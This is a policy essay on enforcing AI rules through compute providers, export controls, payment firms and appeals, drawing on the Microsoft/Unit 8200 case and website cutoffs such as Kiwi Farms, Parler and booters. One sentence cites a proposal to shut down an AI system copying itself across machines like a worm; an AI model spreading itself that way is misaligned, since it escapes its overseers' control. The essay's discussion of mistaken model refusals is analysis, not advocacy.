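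Compute providers are best placed to enforce rules about who may train or run large AI systems, because these rules depend mostly on the customer's identity and how much computing it uses. Rules about individual uses depend on facts that the provider doesn't have.

| Rule | What the enforcer must know | Can a compute provider find out without reading customer data? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies from certain countries may not rent more than a set amount | Who owns the customer, how many chips it uses | Usually, unless the customer hides its owners |
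| Developers must report very large training runs | Number of chips, time, type of work | Probably, unless the customer splits or disguises the run |
| Developers may not train on stolen medical records | Contents of the training data | No |
| Nobody may use AI to write scam messages | What the messages say and why someone sends them | No |
| Nobody may use the service for mass surveillance | Where the data came from and what the customer does with it | Rarely, without outside evidence |

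The size of the penalty matters as much as the quality of the evidence. Suppose a startup rents 1,000 chips and serves 200,000 people, 50 of whom use its model for scams. Shutting off the chips would stop the 50 scammers but also cut off the other 199,950 users. The startup could close the 50 accounts instead, but the provider can demand this only if somebody has told it about the scams.

A shutdown makes more sense when the customer itself is the wrongdoer. If police show a provider that a ransomware gang has rented 16 of its chips, the provider can end the rental without affecting anyone else. Heim and colleagues also suggest shutting down an AI system that is copying itself from machine to machine like a computer worm. The provider may then be the only party able to act quickly enough.

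### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft enforced a usage rule, its ban on mass surveillance of civilians, against part of a government. It could do this without reading the customer's data because journalists had supplied much of the information it could not see.

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, to store huge numbers of recorded phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence.

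Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military and announced in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI services to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged, however, that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. Nine days after the August report, it opened a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run it. Microsoft said that storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians would break its terms of service.

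On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Smith wrote that the reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had never accessed the ministry's content. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including details of how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith also credited the Guardian with providing information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself because of its customer privacy commitments.

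Storage records alone would have shown that a military customer kept a lot of data in Europe, which breaks no rule. The leaks and interviews showed why those records mattered. A provider cannot count on such help, especially with a small customer that no newspaper is investigating.

Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. It could be this selective because the ministry held separate subscriptions for different work. If one subscription had served both the surveillance project and a military hospital, Microsoft would have had a harder choice.

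The decision probably did not deprive the unit of its recordings. The Guardian reported that the collection, as much as 8,000 terabytes, had left the Dutch data center within days of the August article, several weeks before Microsoft acted. Its intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions about this. Microsoft did stop supplying services for a use it prohibited, and moving was an inconvenience for the unit. But a customer can keep its data after losing its provider if it has a few weeks' warning and can turn to another large cloud company.

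### From customer checks to export licenses

The US government has mostly asked compute providers to enforce rules about who the customer is. For years, though, export law allowed foreign companies to rent chips that they could not buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

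The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) would require US cloud providers to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and to verify the customer's identity before opening an account. If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to identify anyone who exercises substantial control over it or owns at least 25% of it. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have the same duties. Providers would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used, and would report foreign customers' training of certain large models.

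The proposal covered free trials, which would make it harder to open many anonymous accounts. It also required a plan for customers the provider could not identify, with options from closer monitoring to closing the account, and some form of redress. But once a provider established that a customer and its owners were American, the remaining duties would not apply. Heim and colleagues would extend record keeping to domestic customers who use enough computing to build the most advanced systems.

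President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025. In March 2025, AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as proposed. In June 2026, members of Congress were asking for similar checks in a new bill.

That bill is the Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on June 26, 2026. Published accounts disagree about its main effect. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes it as letting cloud providers voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. The sponsors argue that current law deters such reports because it prevents companies from giving customer content or records to the government. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) cites the bill's text as requiring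 KYC checks, so that providers can tell whether certain foreign entities are training AI models in US data centers. If the bill does require these checks, providers would have to check every customer, rather than just being allowed to report those they suspect.

Commerce went further with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. It covers overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. It therefore treats a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company as Chinese.

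The rule binds three groups:

- *Chip exporters* need a license if they know that the chips will go to such a data center. In US export law, knowing includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by avoiding questions.
- *Data center owners and operators* need a license if they begin supplying these customers later, even if the chips first arrived for another purpose. Those that already supplied them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or stop. Otherwise they face future export restrictions.
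- *Foreign chip foundries*, which manufacture chips for other companies, must also investigate their customers.

All of them have to check who directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, so checking the customer's own address is not enough. BIS will judge license applications case by case.

The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than those who train the largest models, but not those who rent only a few dozen chips.

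According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators must add together data centers that they have linked to work as a unified whole. This makes it harder to split one large customer among several buildings. It may not help when the buildings belong to unrelated companies, none of which knows what the customer rents from the others.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems will be especially hard to police. It lets online shops and social media companies use the chips without a license to choose which products or videos a person sees. A provider can check who owns a company and count its chips, but it would need to know what the chips are doing to confirm that the exemption applies. A social media company could use the same machines to recommend videos one month and train a chatbot the next.

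The rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This gives US cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in those countries and could leave customers there with fewer providers.

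It is also unusually hard to tell who is responsible for the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although BIS has to administer it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they knew of no earlier BIS rule that had come from outside BIS. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. Data center operators who relied on the government's advice from 2009 and 2014 may now worry about their past business.

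The rule applies only when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The Cloud Security Act addresses that case. Another bill, from Representative Michael Lawler, would extend US export controls to remote access more generally. It had passed the House but not the Senate when the new rule came out, Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. The June export order on Anthropic's Claude models was different because it restricted access to particular models, whatever chips they ran on.

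### Where blocked customers can go

The November rule had an immediate effect on business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarizes work by the chip research firm of that name, reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or canceled by early December. NVIDIA had reportedly told partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks had put related loans on hold. The dollar figure measures disruption to suppliers but does not show how much computing power Chinese developers lost, since some of the canceled business may have had nothing to do with China and some of the customers may find chips elsewhere.

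Many restricted chips are already in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos et al., SemiAnalysis, 2026) estimates that NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up there despite the export rules. That would be around a million chips if they were all H100s, which each use about 1.4 kilowatts including their share of cooling and other equipment. A Chinese company that uses these chips in China does not need a foreign provider, and a Chinese provider has little reason to enforce American rules.

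The US government has itself allowed some chip sales to China. In January 2026 it began to review license applications for certain advanced chips case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). One condition in the Federal Register (2026) is that the company receiving the chips must use rigorous KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access, so the government depends on the buyer in China to check who uses them.

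AIAIAI.FYI also reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may now train models at home and run them for customers overseas. The rule covers both training and running models, but it will probably be easier to enforce against training, because a developer can spread copies of a finished model across many small data centers, each of which might stay below the limit.

Heim and colleagues expected customers to move to countries with weaker oversight, and argued that their plan would succeed only if many governments adopted it. The United States has more influence than most countries because many data centers use American chips. BIS has warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for them to buy chips. Those threats could persuade Malaysia to check its data centers, but they will have less effect on countries that can buy Chinese chips.

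People who want to misuse AI for scams or hacking need far fewer chips than a company training a large model, so they have more places to get them. Some online marketplaces let small businesses and even individuals rent out spare graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI runs on. A server with eight GPUs can run many capable open-weight models, and eight H100s have about 1% of the processing power at which the November rule applies. Stricter KYC checks at the large cloud companies would push some of these people toward small providers with looser checks. Extending the checks to every small provider would be expensive and would require many lawful customers to hand over identity documents, while a criminal could still use a stolen account.

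Compute providers can't enforce rules on people who use their own hardware. Someone can make sexual deepfakes with an image model on a gaming computer at home, and no provider will have a record of it. A group that wants to train one of the world's largest models can avoid providers only if it can buy tens of thousands of advanced chips and build a data center to hold them.

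## What cutting off internet services has achieved

Researchers have measured the results of very few AI cutoffs. They know more about website cutoffs, because companies and police have been withdrawing services from websites since at least 2010, and outsiders can count a site's posts or visitors before and after. Some of these cutoffs barely changed what people did online, while others put sellers out of business.

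### Five well-known cases

| Target | Who withdrew service | What prompted it | What happened to the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | Amazon (hosting), EveryDNS (domain name service), PayPal, Visa, Mastercard | It published secret US diplomatic cables | Found new hosting within days but lost most of its donations |
| Daily Stormer, 2017 | GoDaddy and Google (domain names), Cloudflare (protection against attacks) | The neo-Nazi site attacked a woman killed at a rally in Charlottesville | Came back at other addresses |
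| 8chan, 2019 | Cloudflare, then others | Mass shooters had posted on the message board | Came back as 8kun |
| Parler, 2021 | Amazon (hosting) | The attack on the US Capitol | Returned with another host after about six weeks |
| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | Cloudflare, other protection companies, backbone networks | Members harassed a Canadian trans activist | Went down twice for about a week, then returned with about half its activity |

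WikiLeaks had little trouble replacing its servers, and supporters put copies of the site at more than a thousand other addresses. But WikiLeaks could not replace the card networks, and in October 2011 it suspended publishing to raise money, saying that the payment companies had cost it 95% of its income.

In three of these cases, Cloudflare had protected the sites from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many computers flood a site with traffic until it stops responding. Controversial sites attract such attacks, so losing protection can take a site offline even though nobody has deleted its files. Looney (2023) argued in *Content moderation through removal of service* that extremist sites cannot operate without this protection, citing the sites that went down after Cloudflare dropped them. That may be true of most such sites, but the owner of Kiwi Farms eventually built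 his own protection.

### Kiwi Farms lost about half its activity

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members collect personal information about people, many of them transgender, and harass them. In August 2022 a member falsely told police in London, Ontario, that a trans activist there had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. She started a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum. Cloudflare at first refused but dropped it on September 3, citing an immediate threat to human life.

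Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, could measure what followed because their group had been collecting the forum's public posts for years. They had 10.1 million posts by about 59,000 users, going back to 2013. They also used estimates of web traffic, messages from the forum's Telegram channels and posts from its main rival, Lolcow Farm. They compared the two months before Cloudflare's decision with the four months after it.

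Cloudflare's withdrawal alone cut posting by only about 20%, because the forum was still available at a Russian address protected by another company, DDoS-Guard. DDoS-Guard withdrew two days later. A third protection company and a domain supplier dropped the forum on September 15, and it went down completely from September 19 to 26. In late October, several of the largest backbone networks, which connect other networks, refused to carry the forum's traffic. It went down for another week, came back on October 30, and then stayed up with few interruptions. At the end of the year, posts, active users and visits were all about half their earlier level.

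Immediately after the cutoff, searches for the forum rose sevenfold and visits rose by about half, though only for a few days. While the forum was down, members talked on Telegram, and most of that activity moved back when the forum returned. The researchers found no significant increase in posting on Lolcow Farm.

About 49% of the 5,159 most active members posted again after September 3, compared with 13% of everyone else. The study describes this as 87% of casual users leaving, which overstates the effect of the cutoff because the figure includes everyone who had posted since 2013, and many of them had probably lost interest years earlier. The drop in daily activity is better evidence of the effect. Nearly 1,500 apparently new members also joined, and for their first two weeks their posts were at least twice as toxic as usual, according to an automated rating.

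None of these numbers measures harassment. The researchers had no police reports or other data on what happened to victims, so they could not tell whether harm fell by half when posting did. The core members who remained still posted about three times a day, down from three and a half. If they did most of the harassing, harm to victims may have fallen less than traffic did.

Campaigners think the study understated what they achieved. In *Reverse engineering hate*, a talk on behalf of the group End Kiwi Farms, Fong-Jones (2023) reported that 12 volunteers had gotten 42 providers to drop the forum in 16 months. They had spent thousands of hours on this and about £100,000 on litigation, with legal teams in four countries, and had also received some free legal help. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *How hate sites evade the censor*, the Cambridge researchers who hosted the talk put the legal costs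 at more than $100,000.

The volunteers' work was slow because of how Kiwi Farms had arranged its suppliers. Most websites depend on three to five companies, but the forum bought its data center space, network connections, domain and protection separately, often through shell companies. The volunteers would complain to the nearest supplier, wait a week, then take the refusal to that company's own supplier and wait several more weeks. The forum's owner published complaints he received, which exposed the senders to abuse.

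Fong-Jones argued that the study's four months were too short to judge an effort that took years, and that much of the campaign happened in private, where the researchers could not see it. She added that some of the "new" members might have been old ones who had lost their passwords, and that Kiwi Farms might be an exception because of its unusual owner and funding.

The point about passwords is hard to settle because the researchers looked for returning members by comparing usernames. They found only 83 among 1,571 new accounts, but they would have missed anyone who chose a completely different name. The objection about timing is stronger. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson saw the Twitter campaign fade from nearly 900 posts on its busiest day to almost none within weeks and concluded that the campaigners had lost interest, but the volunteers were still at work. Light Blue Touchpaper reports that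 by April 2023 they had persuaded all the top-level backbone networks to drop the forum, and that from May to July it operated mainly on the dark web, which people can reach only with special software.

But over an even longer period, the evidence favors the forum. *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) describes how the owner bought his own servers, spread them across several countries and wrote his own system for filtering out attacks. When Cloudflare had a major outage in November 2025, X and ChatGPT became hard to reach, but Kiwi Farms stayed online. Yen relies heavily on the owner's public posts, and the owner has a reason to exaggerate. For example, he announced in January 2023 that no top-level network was still blocking him, but the campaigners say they won over the last of those networks three months later. Both statements could be true if some networks stopped blocking him and then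 started again.

Visa, Mastercard and PayPal dropped the forum Kiwi Farms in 2016, and hundreds of companies that rent out small servers banned it between 2014 and 2019. These bans may have cost the owner money, but Vu, Hutchings and Anderson found no effect on the forum's activity. Its members post for free, and its owner was willing to run it without much income.

### Parler's users went to other sites

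Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, had around 2.3 million daily users when Amazon stopped hosting it on January 11, 2021. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) uses data from Nielsen, a company that pays people to let it track their browsing. Nielsen's panels covered 76,677 desktop users and 36,028 phone users in the United States. With this data, the researchers could follow the same people from one site to another, which those who studied the closure of MrDeepfakes could not do.

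The researchers compared 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe sites such as Gab, Rumble and Telegram. For each group, they calculated how much the chance of visiting a site on a given day changed between December and the weeks when Parler was offline. They then subtracted one change from the other:

effect of the cutoff = change among Parler users − change among comparison users

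The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the excitement after the Capitol attack. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This assumption is plausible because their activity had followed similar trends in December.

| Chance of visiting on a given day | Desktop | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | 7.4 percentage points lower | 17.6 points lower |
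| Other fringe sites | 10.9 points higher | 15.9 points higher |
| Any fringe site, including Parler | No significant change | No significant change |

Amazon's decision was very effective against Parler itself, but the researchers found no overall decrease in its users' activity. With a few hundred people in each panel, they could have missed a modest one. They could also have underestimated the move to other sites. If the arrival of Parler's users made Gab livelier, the comparison group may have visited Gab more often too, and subtracting that group's change would have removed part of the increase.

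Visits are also an imperfect measure of harm. Someone who replaced an hour of planning a riot on Parler with an hour of watching videos on Rumble would count as equally active. The weeks after the Capitol attack were unusual. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that banning individual people may have different effects from closing a whole site.

Other research supports that warning. *No Easy Way Out* cites studies of a pro-Trump community that Reddit had banned. Its members posted less after the community moved to its own website, but those who moved became more toxic. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that bans on individual influencers reduced the attention they got across the internet. An influencer who loses an account has to persuade each follower to come along, and the followers can easily find someone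 else to watch. When Parler's users lost their platform, several similar ones were already open.

### Three banks behind most spam sales

The strongest case for cutting off payments comes from research on email spam. In 2010, much spam advertised pharmaceuticals, fake luxury watches and pirated software. The sellers wanted card payments from ordinary Western customers, so each needed a bank willing to accept those payments for it.

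In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced everything these sellers depended on. They collected almost a billion web addresses from three months of spam, visited the sites, and identified the companies that supplied domain names and hosting. They also placed more than 100 orders. They could identify the bank that received the money for 76 of these, and those payments went to only 13 banks.

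| What the sellers needed | How concentrated the supply was | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the advertised domains | Less than $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | One Romanian provider hosted just over 10% of the sites' web servers | As little as $30 a month, from thousands of providers |
| Card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of the advertised goods | At least five days, fees, and money the payment company could withhold |

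The registrar is a weaker target than the bank, as the last column shows. A seller who lost a domain could buy another within minutes, but getting a new bank account for card payments took days or weeks of checks, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many sellers changed banks during that time, but with one exception they moved to banks already on the list.

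Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse card payments to the few banks that served spammers. A handful of test purchases could keep the list of those banks up to date faster than the sellers could find new banks. The researchers had calculated how much spam a payment cutoff could affect but had not tried one.

Brand owners soon began targeting the accounts that counterfeit shops use to take payments. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes how they buy something from a shop to find out which account receives the money, then complain to Visa or Mastercard. In late 2011 a large software company began doing this to every seller of pirated copies it could find. Nearly all the accounts it complained about stopped taking payments within a month. Sellers often also lost money their banks held as security, sometimes more than $1 million. Many found another bank,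 and the company complained about the new account too. Within weeks several sellers had closed, and one told its salespeople to stop sending customers because its bank had stopped working.

Some sellers adapted. Two kept their accounts by dropping the complaining company's products and continuing to sell pirated copies of other firms' software. Pharmacies disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, though card networks fine this practice. McCoy reports that payment processors working with counterfeiters built systems to detect and reject investigators' test purchases, and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. But a business that sells to strangers cannot easily keep investigators out without losing sales. When one pharmacy network demanded photo identification from new customers, its salespeople complained that most buyers gave up.

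### Attack-for-hire sites returned within days

A "booter" is a website that lets anyone launch a DDoS attack without technical skill, for as little as a few dollars a month. Teenagers use booters to knock opponents out of online games or interrupt school exams. By 2017 PayPal had closed many booters' accounts. The booters' income dropped significantly, and they switched to cryptocurrency.

Police have seized booters' domain names several times, and in December 2018 the FBI seized those of 15 sites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet service providers, and found that attacks fell only temporarily afterwards. One booter quickly resumed under a new domain.

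In a much larger operation that began on December 14, 2022, the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then working, and police arrested seven people in the United States and Britain. American registrars and Cloudflare helped redirect visitors to a police warning. Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters to make customers distrust the real ones. A second wave followed in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) combined four sets of attack records with traffic to the seized domains, which went to a page the researchers ran.

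| | First wave, December 2022 | Second wave, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11, nine of them for the second time |
| Returned under a new domain | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on the number of attacks | 20–40% lower, for at most about six weeks | None clearly visible |

The first wave did serious damage to the booters it hit. Those that came back had 80–90% fewer visits than before, even though most had kept almost the same name. Many customers did not find the new address or did not trust it. Twenty-three operators did not return, and one wrote on Telegram that the income was risky and more police action was coming.

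The takedown did much less to reduce attacks. If attacks fell by 30% for a full six weeks, it prevented about 1.8 weeks' worth, or 3.5% of a normal year's total. The true figure may be lower, because recorded attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. Two of the four datasets showed a significant decrease at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, so the researchers treat their estimate as an upper limit.

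The difference between visits and attacks probably comes from customers moving to other booters. About a quarter of the visitors to seized domains tried more than one of them, so many people already knew several booters. The two largest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both waves, and smaller ones opened to replace those that had closed. The operation included arrests, which no private company can make, so a company acting alone would probably achieve less.

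One of the cheapest measures targeted booters' potential customers rather than their suppliers. For six months from December 2017, the National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google ads warning people in Britain who searched for booters that using one was a crime. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on other countries continued to rise, but the effect disappeared soon after the ads ended.

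### Lawful games that disappeared

In 2025 payment firms again showed their influence, this time over lawful material. An Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, objected to video games that depicted rape and incest and asked payment companies to stop serving the shops that sold them. In July, Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, removed a number of adult games and banned content that broke the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. A week later itch.io, a smaller shop popular with independent developers, hid all its adult games from search and browsing while it reviewed them.

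Itch.io said it had to act quickly to keep its ability to take payments. It hid thousands of works, most of which had nothing to do with the games in the complaint. Customers could not find lawful erotic stories or games about sexuality, and the people who made them lost sales. Itch.io began restoring free adult works about a week later, but paid ones had to wait while it looked for a payment company that would accept them.

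These two shops removed lawful products to avoid a payment ban, so no payment firm had to carry out its threat. Kiwi Farms, by contrast, kept going for years after an actual ban. The shops were large, legitimate businesses that depended on card sales, and they had thousands of developers who had done nothing to provoke the dispute.

Small communities can be even more vulnerable to losing service. According to EFF, platforms that serve marginalized groups or are based outside rich countries seldom have the same choice of replacement suppliers as better-funded sites. EFF reports that in 2018 Cloudflare refused service to Switter, a platform run by and for sex workers, who used it to meet and vet clients safely. Cloudflare said it was trying to understand a new American law against sex trafficking.

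### What made a cutoff last

Cutoffs lasted longest when the target could not easily replace what it had lost. A booter got a new domain within hours, and Parler's users already had several other social networks, but the spammers had only a few banks to choose from. However, the suppliers whose withdrawal would hurt most may also be the most reluctant to withdraw. Harica, a Greek company, is one of only two that issue security certificates for dark-web sites. In May 2023 it gave notice that it would revoke Kiwi Farms' certificates, but postponed the decision a day later because the forum had so few alternatives.

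Card companies had a large effect on pirated-software sellers and little on Kiwi Farms because the sellers depended more on income. Dependence on income also explains why the image site Civitai gave up its models of real people after years of ignoring critics. WikiLeaks falls in between, since it could keep its existing documents online without donations but needed money to publish new ones.

Repeated enforcement helped only when the target had to work harder to recover from each round than the enforcer did to carry it out. A software company could spend a few tens of dollars on a test purchase and make a seller lose a bank account that had taken weeks to get. When police seized booters a second time, the operators were better prepared, and some needed only an hour to get a new domain working. The second wave also hit people who had already shown they would not quit. Campaigners against Kiwi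 Farms had to work for weeks on each supplier, while the site's owner could sometimes replace one in a day.

Once ordinary suppliers had stopped serving Kiwi Farms, its owner's technical skill mattered most. He could maintain the forum's software, run his own network and write his own protection against attacks. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson conclude that cutoffs are unlikely to work well against such a person unless someone can arrest or otherwise stop him. Most people who run websites have neither his ability nor his determination, so the Kiwi Farms case is a poor guide to how cutoffs would affect an average site.

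These conditions often occur together, and there are too few cases to measure how much each one matters. They are also more common among lawful targets than among criminals. An independent game developer depends on card payments, has no shell companies and will not lie to a bank. A payment cutoff can therefore work better against her than against a professional counterfeiter, so a cutoff's ability to end a business is a poor test of whether it is a good way to enforce a rule.

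### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Some AI misuse, like a website, needs hosting every day and an audience that knows where to find it. A nudify service that loses its domain and card payments will probably do about as badly as the booters did, losing many customers, some of them to competitors. The relays that resell access to Claude also need customers, but many take payment in yuan, so Visa and Mastercard have less power over them than over spammers who sell to Americans.

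For websites, losing their audience was often the most lasting part of the damage, as with the booters' 80–90% drop in visits. A romance scammer may use an AI model every day, but his victims don't know or care which one, so he wouldn't lose them if Anthropic closed his account. He could sign up with another provider, change an address and a key in his software, and continue the same conversations that afternoon. His only losses would be the expense and trouble of opening a new account.

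The comparison does not apply to someone who needs only a single answer. Kiwi Farms lost about 15 days of posts while it was offline because people had to come back to the forum to use it. If a model explains how to make a dangerous pathogen, closing the user's account afterwards does not take the explanation away. The same applies to an open-weight model, which a person needs to download only once. For these uses, enforcement has to happen before the answer or the download, and evidence about how quickly websites recover from a cutoff does not show how well a refusal or a gated download works.

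AI companies have one advantage over web hosts when they cut someone off. A website can move to a new server and look the same, but an attacker who loses access to the strongest model may have to use a weaker one. Because open-weight models trail the best closed ones, a successful ban could deny an attacker a new ability for a few months. The advantage disappears if the attacker can buy access to the same model through a relay, or only needs a convincing email, which older models can write.

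It will also be harder to find out whether AI cutoffs work. Researchers could count Kiwi Farms' posts because they were public, and Nielsen's panels let them follow Parler's users to other sites. Prompts are private, and a provider that bans an account normally cannot see what the user does elsewhere. It may accurately report that misuse of its own model fell after a round of bans, even if the banned users moved to other models. Parler's traffic collapsed after Amazon cut it off, but its users were just as active on other sites. To know whether total misuse fell, researchers would need data from several providers about the same people, and they would still have none for anyone who switched to a model running on their own computer.

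## Mistakes, reasons and appeals at each layer

Mistakes happen at every layer of enforcement, and some layers offer much better ways to correct them than others. When itch.io hid lawful works in 2025, for example, their developers had no obvious way to challenge the payment firms behind the decision.

### Six standards for fair enforcement

Civil society groups and academics wrote the best-known standards for internet companies. The Manila Principles on Intermediary Liability (2015) address firms that carry other people's content, such as internet providers and social networks. They call for a chance to be heard before a restriction takes effect, or as soon as possible afterward in an emergency, and for the least restrictive technical means. The Santa Clara Principles (2018, revised in 2021) ask companies to publish numbers, notify users and hear appeals. EFF helped write both documents.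 Together with European Union law, they suggest six standards:

- *Notice*: the company tells people that it has acted against them.
- *Reasons*: it identifies the rule and the conduct that broke it, and discloses whether software made the decision.
- *Human review*: a person who did not make the original decision looks at the case.
- *Appeal*: the customer can add information, and the company promptly reverses its mistakes.
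- *Outside review*: someone the company does not control can examine the decision.
- *Published figures*: outsiders can see how often the company acts and how often it reverses itself.

A provider that sees a ransomware attack in progress can't reasonably hold a hearing before it closes the account, but it can explain and reconsider the decision afterward.

### Who has these rights under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes several of these standards binding, but different articles apply to different companies:

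| Article | Who must comply | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Hosting services, which store information for their customers | A statement of reasons by the time the restriction starts, with the rule, the facts and any use of automation |
| 20 | Online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread customers' information to the public | At least six months to complain free of charge, and a decision that does not rely on software alone |
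| 21 | Online platforms | Review by a certified outside body, free or for a small fee, though its decision does not bind the platform |

Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21 but not from Article 17. Article 20 also lets people who report content complain if the platform decides to leave it up.

A model host such as Hugging Face fits the DSA's definition of an online platform, since it stores other people's models and offers them to the public. App stores fit it too. A cloud company that only stores a customer's data is normally just a hosting service, so it must give reasons for its decisions but doesn't have to offer an appeal. Payment firms fall outside the DSA.

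Chatbots are harder to classify. EU lawmakers adopted the DSA in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and gave chatbots no category of their own. A chatbot stores what the user writes, but it produces the answers itself and shows them to only one person. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, its catalog of customized chatbots, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1, but does not list OpenAI's API. The letter says users can challenge "certain" moderation decisions under Article 20. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the law.

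A person in Paris who loses a ChatGPT account may therefore have a stronger right to an appeal than a Paris startup that loses access to the API its whole business depends on. However, regulators and courts will have to settle which articles apply to a product, even if the company includes it in a transparency report.

### How the layers compare

| Who enforces the rule | Notice and reasons | Appeal | Outside review | Published figures |
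|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, by refusing | Immediate notice, sometimes with a reason | None | None | Developers' own test results |
| API provider, by banning an account | Possible, but not guaranteed everywhere | Yes | Court or arbitration, or an EU body if Article 21 applies | Worldwide totals from Anthropic, EU counts from OpenAI |
| Model host or app store | A duty in the EU | A duty in the EU | An EU body, or a court | A duty in the EU |
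| Payment firm | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Court or arbitration | No duty under the DSA |
| Compute provider | Reasons are a duty in the EU when it acts against content | Depends on the provider | Court or arbitration | A duty in the EU |

API providers offer more explanations and appeals than the other AI layers, but much of this is at the provider's discretion. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* states that the company "may notify" a user of its reasons and "may reassess" the decision if the user appeals. It commits OpenAI only to reversing the action if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI could therefore ban someone without an explanation and ignore the appeal, at least where no law requires more.

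Further down the stack, the people harmed by a mistake are often not the enforcer's customers. A game developer on itch.io has a contract with itch.io, not with the card network. Even a generous appeal procedure at the card network would be open only to itch.io, which might delete a few games rather than argue about them.

### A refusal leaves nothing to appeal

A user can see at once when a model refuses. The model may give a reason in its answer, but that reason may not mention any rule in the usage policy. The refusal doesn't open a case that a reviewer could later overturn. Anthropic's EU report describes the protections trained into Claude as "safety-by-design", separate from the content moderation it counts. A user who gets a mistaken refusal can rephrase the question, which may help if the wording caused the refusal but not if the model avoids the whole subject.

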